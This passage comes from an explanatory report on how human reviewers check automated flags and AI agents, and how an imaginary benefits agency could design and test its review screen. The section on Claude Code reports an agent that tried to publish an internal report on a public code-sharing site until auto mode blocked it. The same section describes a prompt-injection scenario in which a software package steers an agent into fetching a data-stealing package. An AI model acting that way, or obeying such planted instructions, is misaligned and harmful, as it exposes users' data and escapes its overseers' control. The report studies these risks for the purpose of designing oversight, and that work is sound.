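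Professionals have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They spread the cases out enough that only about 1% of mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the mammograms showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work.

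The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. They also raised fewer false alarms there (20% against 27%), though that difference could be chance. The usual explanation is that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that earlier studies consistently attributed the extra misses mainly to this stricter standard, not to a poorer ability to distinguish targets from everything else.

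A stricter standard can be sensible. If those error rates applied to 10,000 women of whom 30 had cancer, the radiologists would miss about five more cancers at work than in the laboratory but raise about 700 fewer false alarms. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but people make it without anyone having decided that they should.

This seems to conflict with the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, in which people became worse at recognising the common type of image. Feedback may explain the difference. In several classification tasks that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed rare items more often when researchers told them after each answer whether they were right. Without feedback, the effect disappeared or reversed, and people began to see the rare category where it wasn't. Reviewers at a benefits agency who never learn how their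 decisions turned out may therefore stop too many valid claims, and may let more invalid ones through once the agency starts telling them.

Boredom may contribute too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, they attributed more than half of the difference in misses between the two groups to mind wandering. The task was far duller than reading a claim, and people may not report their lapses accurately.

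In laboratory studies, showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at did not help, and making them wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They instead added displays that always contained a target and revealed it afterwards. People then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones, and it seemed to come from making targets appear more common. An agency that added known false wage slips to its queue might therefore detect more false wage slips but improve little at detecting shared bank accounts.

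Selecting cases for review makes problems more common among the cases reviewers see. Only 1% of the imaginary agency's claims are invalid, but 14% of those in its review queue are. When software asks a person to approve nearly everything, problems are about as rare among the cases that person reviews as they are overall.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. As with doctors' overrides, the rate alone is ambiguous, because most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore tested people with commands they should have refused.

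A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated check.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
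|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because they refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. But people who saw only a few prompts might have read them more carefully.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the idea that repetition makes approval automatic, though part of the fall may have occurred because testers who worked quickly reached 50 prompts more often. Repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because even at their early rate testers would have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may already have had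 a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The code the testers worked on was not their own, so they would have lost nothing by approving a command that deleted it. A developer with a live database would probably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

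Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can estimate an average across 1,053 people but can't show how much one person's attention varies, or whether catching one dangerous command makes someone more alert to the next. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March test of its two-stage check found that it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so auto mode did not get its score by blocking everything, but the August experiment has no matching figure.

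These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for developers working on their own projects. The limits are less likely to reverse the comparison with auto mode, because to match it, developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had marked for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

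### The other 11%

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not make people safe and that auto mode is better. But he points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

How much the 11% matters depends on how often an agent attempts something dangerous. The testers let through 86% of the planted commands, about eight times as many as auto mode. If auto mode led people to leave agents running long enough for the agents to attempt eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as before. Anthropic presents longer unattended work as one of the main benefits of auto mode, so some increase is likely.

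Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its models in auto mode, and none of 720 such attacks succeeded. Willison suggests a harder case, in which the agent's command would look routine. A software package might tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running its tests, and the second package might steal the user's data.

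A person reading the permission prompt would see the same routine command, so this doesn't support returning to manual approval. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That protects the user even if nobody notices the attack, but it limits what the agent can do.

### Asking less often, about larger matters

The same users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They are evidently willing to disagree with the agent when it asks about something they care about. Users can judge a plan by comparing it with what they wanted, because it covers the whole task, but a single command may be hard to interpret without knowing what came before it.

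The two rates can't show how much of the difference comes from asking less often. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, and plans probably need changing more often than commands do. Anthropic also didn't plant dangerous plans to see whether users would catch them. The figures support asking people about plans, but they don't show that 39% is the right rejection rate or that reviewing plans prevents more harm.

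Asking too often can also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. These users might review more actions if the system asked them less often.

Approving a plan can't replace checks on individual actions, because some dangerous actions are not in the plan. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An employee who had approved the original plan would have had no reason to expect that. Auto mode blocked the upload and asked the user what to do, a question a person can usefully answer.

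The imaginary agency could apply the same reasoning to the 4,000 claims a month that it flags because reported earnings do not fit the award. Of these, 422 are invalid. Suppose reviewers are so used to the flags that they catch only 60% of the invalid claims, or 253, and that half of the flags come from small mismatches, where only 4% of claims are invalid. If the agency stops flagging small mismatches, 342 invalid claims remain among the other 2,000 flags. Reviewers would then have half as many flags to read, and would catch more invalid claims than before if their detection rate rose above 74%.

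It is uncertain whether attention would improve that much. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which override rates fell after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts, but also a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. The agency should not assume that removing flags will change a habit reviewers have had for years.

The agency could also combine flags that have a common cause. If an employer reports its wages late, the tool might flag all 200 of its workers who claim benefits. A reviewer who opened the claims one at a time would answer nearly the same question 200 times, and would probably stop reading well before the end. The agency could instead ask one reviewer whether the employer's figures are reliable and apply the answer to every claim. A mistake would then affect 200 people, so an experienced reviewer should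 make the decision and have much more than the usual 15 minutes.

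## Designing a review in which the person can disagree

Reviewers who receive fewer flags have more time for each one, but they may still accept a wrong flag. The likelihood depends partly on the design of the review: what the reviewer sees first, what evidence is available, which choices the screen offers, how much work each choice takes, and what happens to someone who overrides the tool. Researchers have tested changes to most of these features. Many changes that lead people to reject more wrong outputs also lead them to reject more correct ones, so their value depends on how often the tool is right.

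### What the reviewer sees first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Eye doctors in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) spent less time on images that the software had labelled green, even though they knew it checked for only a few symptoms. One remedy is to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool estimated the probability of each finding and put a red triangle beside any rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after giving a provisional answer, which they could then change.

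The radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71% of the findings with a triangle, and those who answered first reported 65%. The triangle itself seems to have affected what they reported. The first group reported 20% of the findings that the tool rated just below 60% and 48% of those it rated just above. The second group reported 25% and 40%. The effect came mostly from less serious findings. When the tool marked a life-threatening condition, the two groups reported it about equally often.

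The next table shows accuracy on the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, so that the right answer was most certain.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's output from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This tool was wrong on 6% of all findings, and the group that answered first was slightly less accurate overall (90% against 91%). At the imaginary agency, six marks in seven are wrong, so the case for asking for an independent judgement is much stronger there.

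Radiologists who answered first took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray, compared with 152 for the other group, though individual speeds varied too much to rule out a modest delay from answering first. But reviewers can also anchor on their own first answer, and these radiologists made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the number that had conflicted with the tool's, although the tool was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool.

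People do revise their judgements when they can compromise. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, both alone and with an AI's estimate. In their final figures, they gave their own estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44, whether or not the AI's was better. A pathologist who had said 40% and then saw 60% would have ended up near 50%. That may be sensible for an estimate, but a benefits reviewer who splits the difference between two earnings figures will probably get the award wrong, whichever figure was right.

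Answering before seeing the AI's advice also doesn't fully protect people who must choose between two options. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, everyone made an initial identification, but members of the public still switched to wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%.

### Forcing a pause

Asking for an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people have to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three kinds in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, offered a suggestion with an explanation. Some participants saw this immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or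 click a button to see it.

| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which almost cancelled the gain.

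The three designs did about equally well, so there is little reason to choose the slowest. A 30-second wait on each of the agency's 5,750 marked claims would take 48 hours of reviewers' time a month. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in this group. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

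Later tests have had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Combining the two may have been useless or even harmful.

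Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. An agency could reasonably try one short question about assumptions, but it should not expect every added question to help.

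### Warning reviewers about mistakes

A warning takes less of reviewers' time than a pause, because they only have to read it once. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They classified pictures of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 pictures, a simulated AI recommended an answer. It was wrong on ten, all with the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

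In the first experiment, the researchers told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
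|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging. Stating the error rate seemed to work better than stating the equivalent success rate, but the only clear difference was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The warnings also led participants to reject almost no additional correct advice. On equally difficult pictures where the AI was right, warned participants made about as many mistakes as the others.

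In the third experiment, the same general warning prevented few errors while the AI was on. The AI caused most of the errors in the groups that used it, since participants who worked without it misclassified only 4% of these pictures. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped once the AI was off, because warned participants then did about as well as those who had never had the AI, while unwarned participants did worse. But the difference in error rates between the warned and unwarned groups (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of a lasting benefit.

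Most participants followed the AI even though they knew it was sometimes wrong. More than 80% of those who used it in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and their estimates of its error rate averaged about 20%, close to the true 17%. A general warning doesn't help reviewers pick out the wrong recommendations. The agency could instead tell them where its tool tends to fail, for example that it often misreads payslips that include expenses. These experiments did not test such a warning, but it would at least give reviewers something to check.

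### Evidence and explanations

Many systems explain their outputs so that people can judge them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Adding a written explanation raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

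The explanations therefore made decisions slightly more accurate, but only because people accepted more advice and most of it was correct. People showed no sign of getting better at recognising wrong advice. About two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice, and even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, would have been more accurate if it had accepted all the advice.

Extra detail can mislead. Some participants also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice by about five percentage points but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. People followed the advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cars so that agreement made the advice no more likely to be correct.

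An explanation that helps with an accurate tool may do harm with an inaccurate one. Suppose explanations changed the agency's reviews as much as they changed the car judgements, and that both changes were real. Reviewers would confirm 4.7 percentage points more of the 800 right marks and 2.3 points more of the 4,950 wrong ones. They would stop 38 more invalid claims, saving £38,000, and 114 more valid ones, at a cost of £57,000.

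Explanations help more when they make the output easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Pointing to the relevant passage may not be enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions. When shown a wrong AI label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and members of the public 76%. Highlighting parts of the text made no notable difference.

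If a message gives the employer's and the claimant's earnings figures, with a link to each record, the reviewer can compare them in a minute. They can do little with a message that a claim has "an unusual earnings pattern". The reviewer also needs evidence that the tool did not use, such as a payslip.

### What it costs to disagree

The screen should offer reviewers choices beyond accepting or rejecting the mark, such as asking the claimant a question or passing the case to a colleague. Otherwise, they must guess when the evidence is incomplete. But they may avoid a choice if it takes more work than the others.

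Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of that extra work with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions from one category of sources in 2020, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors.

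The researchers varied three things at random. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Only some participants had to type the correct value when they rejected one. Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

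Only requiring participants to type a correction changed how well they detected wrong values. Those who had to type one missed more of the wrong values but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work evidently discouraged both mistaken and sound objections. Whether that helps depends on the queue. At the agency, most marks are wrong, so discouraging disagreement would usually be a mistake.

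Three bad suggestions in a row early on did not put people on their guard. The bonus didn't help either, perhaps because it was small and most people could not win it, though participants may also have been trying hard already. Paying reviewers more also will not help them apply a rule they don't understand. Participants caught 82% of values with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules on which emissions count.

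Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. The researchers had surveyed people's views of AI and automation a week before the task, and 1,230 of the final participants had answered. The more sceptical half missed fewer wrong values and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct values. Sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read, so making reviewers more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

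Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether a value is wrong and another correct it. This takes a second person's time, but only on the cases that the first person rejects. Another way to even out the effort is to ask for a documented reason for both agreement and disagreement, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. If a reason took 30 seconds to write, the agency would need another 48 hours a month, and some reasons would be stock phrases, like the ones that compulsory fields produced in hospitals.

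Equal effort makes sense for one kind of mark, but some kinds may need to be harder to override than others. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals whose software used the same list of drug interactions. One hospital graded its alerts by severity. Doctors could not override the most serious alerts, had to respond to the middle grade and could ignore the least serious. The other hospital interrupted doctors in the same way for every interaction.

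Doctors complied with all of the most serious alerts at the first hospital, because the system blocked those orders, and with 34% at the second. The middle grade is a fairer comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override it. They complied with 29% of those alerts at the first hospital, which graded its alerts, and 10% at the second. Doctors at the first hospital may have been more willing to read these alerts because minor ones interrupted them less, but the hospitals could also have differed in other ways. The study also did not establish how many of the extra cancelled orders patients needed.

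Grading saves time on minor alerts, but reviewers may ignore them altogether, as happened with the specialty hospital's lowest-level reminders. An agency should give a mark the lowest grade only if it can accept that reviewers will probably ignore it.

### After an override

The experiments described here did not penalize people for disagreeing with the AI, so they offer little evidence on how reviewers behave when an override could harm them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational to defer to the system, and that people get worse at detecting errors when questioning it seems more trouble than it is worth. This is an opinion article, though it draws on Spatola's own research. The Allegheny County call workers overrode the screen even though they needed a supervisor's approval,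 but a reviewer with weaker doubts might let a mark stand to avoid asking for it.

Some penalties for disagreeing are unintentional. If confirming a mark takes 10 minutes and showing that it is wrong takes 20, an agency that ranks reviewers by the number of claims they finish will put those who disagree most often last. Managers also penalize disagreement if they check every override but no agreements, because a reviewer who wrongly agrees is then much less likely to hear about it. The agency can avoid both problems by allowing the same time for every review and checking equal shares of agreements and overrides.

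Reviewers also need the authority to make an override take effect, which the law may require. If a supervisor has to approve each override, the supervisor is the real reviewer and will usually have read less of the file.

### A screen for a flagged claim

Suppose the agency's tool has flagged a claim because the reported earnings do not fit the award. The claimant reported £860 for the month, but the employer reported paying £1,240. The agency has written to the claimant and is still paying the award. The reviewer has 15 minutes and works through the following screen from top to bottom.

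| Field | What it contains | Minutes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment status | "Payment continues during this review", with the date of the next payment | 1 | The reviewer knows what a delay would do |
| 2. Records | The claimant's report and reply, the employer's report, payslips and bank credits, with dates; no mark, score or colour | 7 | The reviewer can reach an answer from the evidence |
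| 3. First answer | "What were this month's earnings?", with a box for the amount and an option for "cannot tell" | 1 | The reviewer commits to a figure before seeing the tool's |
| 4. The mark | "Employer's figure £1,240, claimant's figure £860", with links to both, and a list of what the tool did not check | 2 | The reviewer can verify the mark instead of trusting it |
| 5. Known mistakes | "89 in 100 of these marks are wrong, often because pay included expenses", then "What does this mark assume?" | 2 | A specific warning and one question direct attention to the likely error |
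| 6. Decision | Four equal buttons, none preselected: award correct; award wrong, send for recalculation; ask the claimant or employer; ask a second reviewer | 1 | No choice is easier than the others, and an unsure reviewer doesn't have to guess |
| 7. Reason | One sentence, whichever button the reviewer chose | 1 | Agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing |

The agency also mixes some unmarked claims into the queue, as DWP does, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the tool marked a claim just because it arrived. For unmarked claims, the fourth field says that the tool found no discrepancy, and the fifth is blank. The reviewer sees the error rate only after giving a first answer, because a reviewer who saw it earlier might assume that the claim was fine and skip the records. The agency has to update the error rate whenever the tool changes.

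The payslip shows that £380 of the employer's payment was a refund of travel expenses, which does not count as earnings. A reviewer who saw the mark first might have assumed £1,240 was correct and looked for why the claimant had left some of it out. A reviewer who has already worked out £860 from the payslip can see that the mark is based on counting the whole payment as wages. The reviewer then chooses "award correct", and the claimant's payments continue unchanged.

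The first answer, the warning and question, and the written reason take four of the 15 minutes. Across the 4,000 claims that the agency flags for this reason each month, these steps take about 270 hours and cost £21,000. At the costs the agency assigns to mistakes, they pay for themselves if they lower both of the reviewers' error rates by about one percentage point, from 10% to 9%.

Nothing happens automatically when the 15-minute allowance ends. The reviewer can take longer or pass the claim to a colleague, and the clock stops while the reviewer waits for an answer from the claimant or employer. If the screen submitted a decision when time ran out, the most difficult claims would be the most likely to get a decision that no reviewer had made.

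## Testing whether the review works

The agency's new screen for earnings flags pays for itself if it lowers reviewers' error rate from 10% to about 9%. The agency's ordinary records can't show whether that happens, or whether the rate was 10% to begin with. They contain reviewers' signatures, approvals and overrides, but not whether the reviewers were right.

### What the usual records leave out

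An article on the legal site Mondaq separates three things that organisations call a control: a policy's promise that a person will review outputs, the mechanism that makes the review happen, and the evidence that the mechanism operated in a particular case. An approval record shows that someone with a reviewer's login pressed a button, but it may be weak evidence that the mechanism operated, because it need not show what information the reviewer had or why they agreed.

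Override rates are as ambiguous for the agency as for hospital alerts. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would override 79% of the tool's marks and stop 720 invalid claims. Reviewers who released 79% of marked claims at random would have the same override rate but stop only 169 invalid claims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Measuring performance on such a task requires both the share of bad cases the person catches and the share of good cases the person wrongly stops, which an override rate combines into one number.

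Checking what happened after an alert is better than counting clicks, but it can also mislead. At Heidelberg University Hospital, prescribing alerts appear in a separate window, and the software can't tell whether a doctor has read them. In *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts*, Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues (2024) instead checked whether each alert disappeared while the prescription continued, and 56% of the 11,428 alerts did. Doctors may have changed many of those prescriptions for reasons other than the alert, and the study had no comparison group.

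*Effect of clinical decision support for severe hypercholesterolemia* (Bangash, Saadatagah and colleagues, 2024) compares treatment at the Mayo Clinic with and without an alert. For the first three months, the clinic's software identified patients with very high cholesterol without telling anyone. It then began alerting clinicians. Clinicians started or strengthened treatment for 54.1% of 800 patients when the alert was visible, and for 48.0% of 800 similar patients when it was hidden. Nearly nine-tenths of the treatment changes that looked like accepted alerts would probably have happened anyway.

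A review needs testing even when the reviewers are confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure. When participants missed these defects, they were often highly confident.

### Silent running

In silent running, the software logs what it would have marked without showing the marks to anyone. The organisation can then count the marks, check a random sample and change the thresholds before the software affects anyone.

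A hospital group in North Carolina ran an alert about opioids and benzodiazepines silently for a month, as Seymour, Leas and colleagues (2016) describe in *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*. The researchers found that one trigger, a patient with more than 30% of an earlier prescription left, applied to about 17% of prescriptions. Many of these were routine refills at scheduled appointments, so they raised the threshold to 50%. Another trigger, three or more recent emergency or urgent care visits with opioid treatment, applied to only 1.58% of prescriptions, so they lowered the threshold to two visits. They then ran the alert silently for another month.

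The panel chose these limits by discussing which patients the triggers caught and missed, but did not measure which patients later came to harm. This gap is common. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was wrong with the patients.

The check is the part that needs a sample size. If the agency runs its tool silently for a month and experienced staff examine 200 of the 5,750 marked claims, they should find about 28 invalid ones. That gives a precision of 14%, with a margin of about five percentage points either way. (All the margins here are for 95% confidence and cover only the luck of the draw.)

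A silent period also provides a baseline, as the silenced sinusitis alert did for Boettcher and colleagues. But a before-and-after comparison requires many cases. Even with 1,600 patients, the Mayo Clinic's difference of six percentage points has a margin of error of about five points. A randomised comparison avoids confusion with other changes over time, and it can be short. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* describes a five-week randomised trial of new wording for a flu vaccine alert. The new wording barely changed how often the alert fired.

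Running a tool silently can't show how reviewers will behave, because they don't see its output. A tool that performs well in a silent test may still lead reviewers to make mistakes once they see what it marks.

### Seeded errors

The agency can test its reviewers by putting cases with known answers into their queue. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one.

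*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport, where about 3% of bags carried a projected threat. It also reports 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, and those who did better on projected images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners overall caught a larger share of the projected threats, so a seeded test is more useful for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

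If the agency's reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, their detection rate is 60%, plus or minus about 10 points. Halving that margin takes 400 seeded errors. Comparing individual reviewers is harder. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

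The agency might add 115 seeded claims a month, or 2% of the queue, which would take about 29 hours to review. Each of its 12 reviewers would see about ten, so collecting 100 per person would take ten months. Measuring the effect of the new screen is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one error rate from 10% to 9%, the agency would need about 13,500 seeded claims before the change and as many after it. It would need only about 60 each time to detect a fall from 30% to 10%. Seeding can reveal a review that is failing badly, but the agency will have to accept small improvements largely without proof.

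The seeds must include good cases as well as bad ones, because a reviewer who stopped everything would catch every error. The airport's data had no usable record of false alarms. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(share of bad cases caught) − *z*(share of good cases wrongly stopped),

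where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 60% of invalid claims and wrongly stops 10% of valid ones has a *d*′ of about 1.5. One who catches 80% but wrongly stops 40% has a *d*′ of 1.1. The latter catches more invalid claims only by stopping more claims of every kind. With 100 claims of each type, a difference of this size could still be chance.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs, which also gives a *d*′ of 1.1. The agency needs the two rates separately to set its thresholds, because they are the *m* and *f* that it has so far assumed to be 10%.

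Test cases seeded into a review queue have to look real to the reviewers. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which may inflate their accuracy. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, therefore disguises test samples as ordinary casework. Case managers separate the analysts from the people who request tests, which *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* considers a precondition for blind testing. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 blind samples between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests.

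A made-up claimant would need matching wage and bank records, and the agency would have to remove the claim before it triggered a payment or a letter. The agency would also have to keep replacing its test claims. At the airport, the average detection rate rose to about 90% over four years, which made it hard to tell good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the test images.

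### Random audits of unmarked cases

Seeded errors test the reviewers, but not the tool that selects claims for them to review. The agency's tool leaves 94,250 claims unmarked each month, including 200 that are invalid. To estimate how many invalid claims the tool misses, the agency has to examine a random sample of the unmarked ones.

A sample of 1,000 claims takes about 250 hours to review and contains about two invalid ones. Finding two is consistent with about 20 to 680 invalid claims in the whole group, so the tool might be catching anywhere from 54% to 97% of invalid claims.

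There is about a 12% chance that the sample contains no invalid claims, but even then the agency can put an upper limit on the share that are invalid. If a share *p* of claims is invalid, the chance of drawing *n* valid claims in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on *p*. For 1,000 claims the bound is 0.3%, so there could still be about 280 invalid claims a month, which is more than the true number.

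Auditing 1,000 claims every month would find about 25 invalid ones in a year and narrow the margin to about 40% of the estimate. The agency could also sample more heavily among claims that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 5,000 such claims contain half of the missed ones. Taking 500 of the sample from that group would find about ten invalid claims instead of two and help the agency learn what its tool misses. This heavier sampling would not improve the estimate of the total, because the agency would examine fewer of the other 89,250 claims.

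Invalid claims are so rare in this group that auditors who misjudged only 1% of valid claims would report ten false findings alongside the two real ones. A senior colleague should therefore re-examine every claim that an auditor calls invalid.

### Selective labels

Without such an audit, the agency learns the outcomes only of claims that somebody examined. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have appeared in court if released, which is one of the outcomes a bail risk tool tries to predict.

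An organisation that investigates only the cases its tool flags can measure the tool's precision but not how many cases it misses. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot had this limitation because HMRC opened enquiries only into people flagged using travel data.

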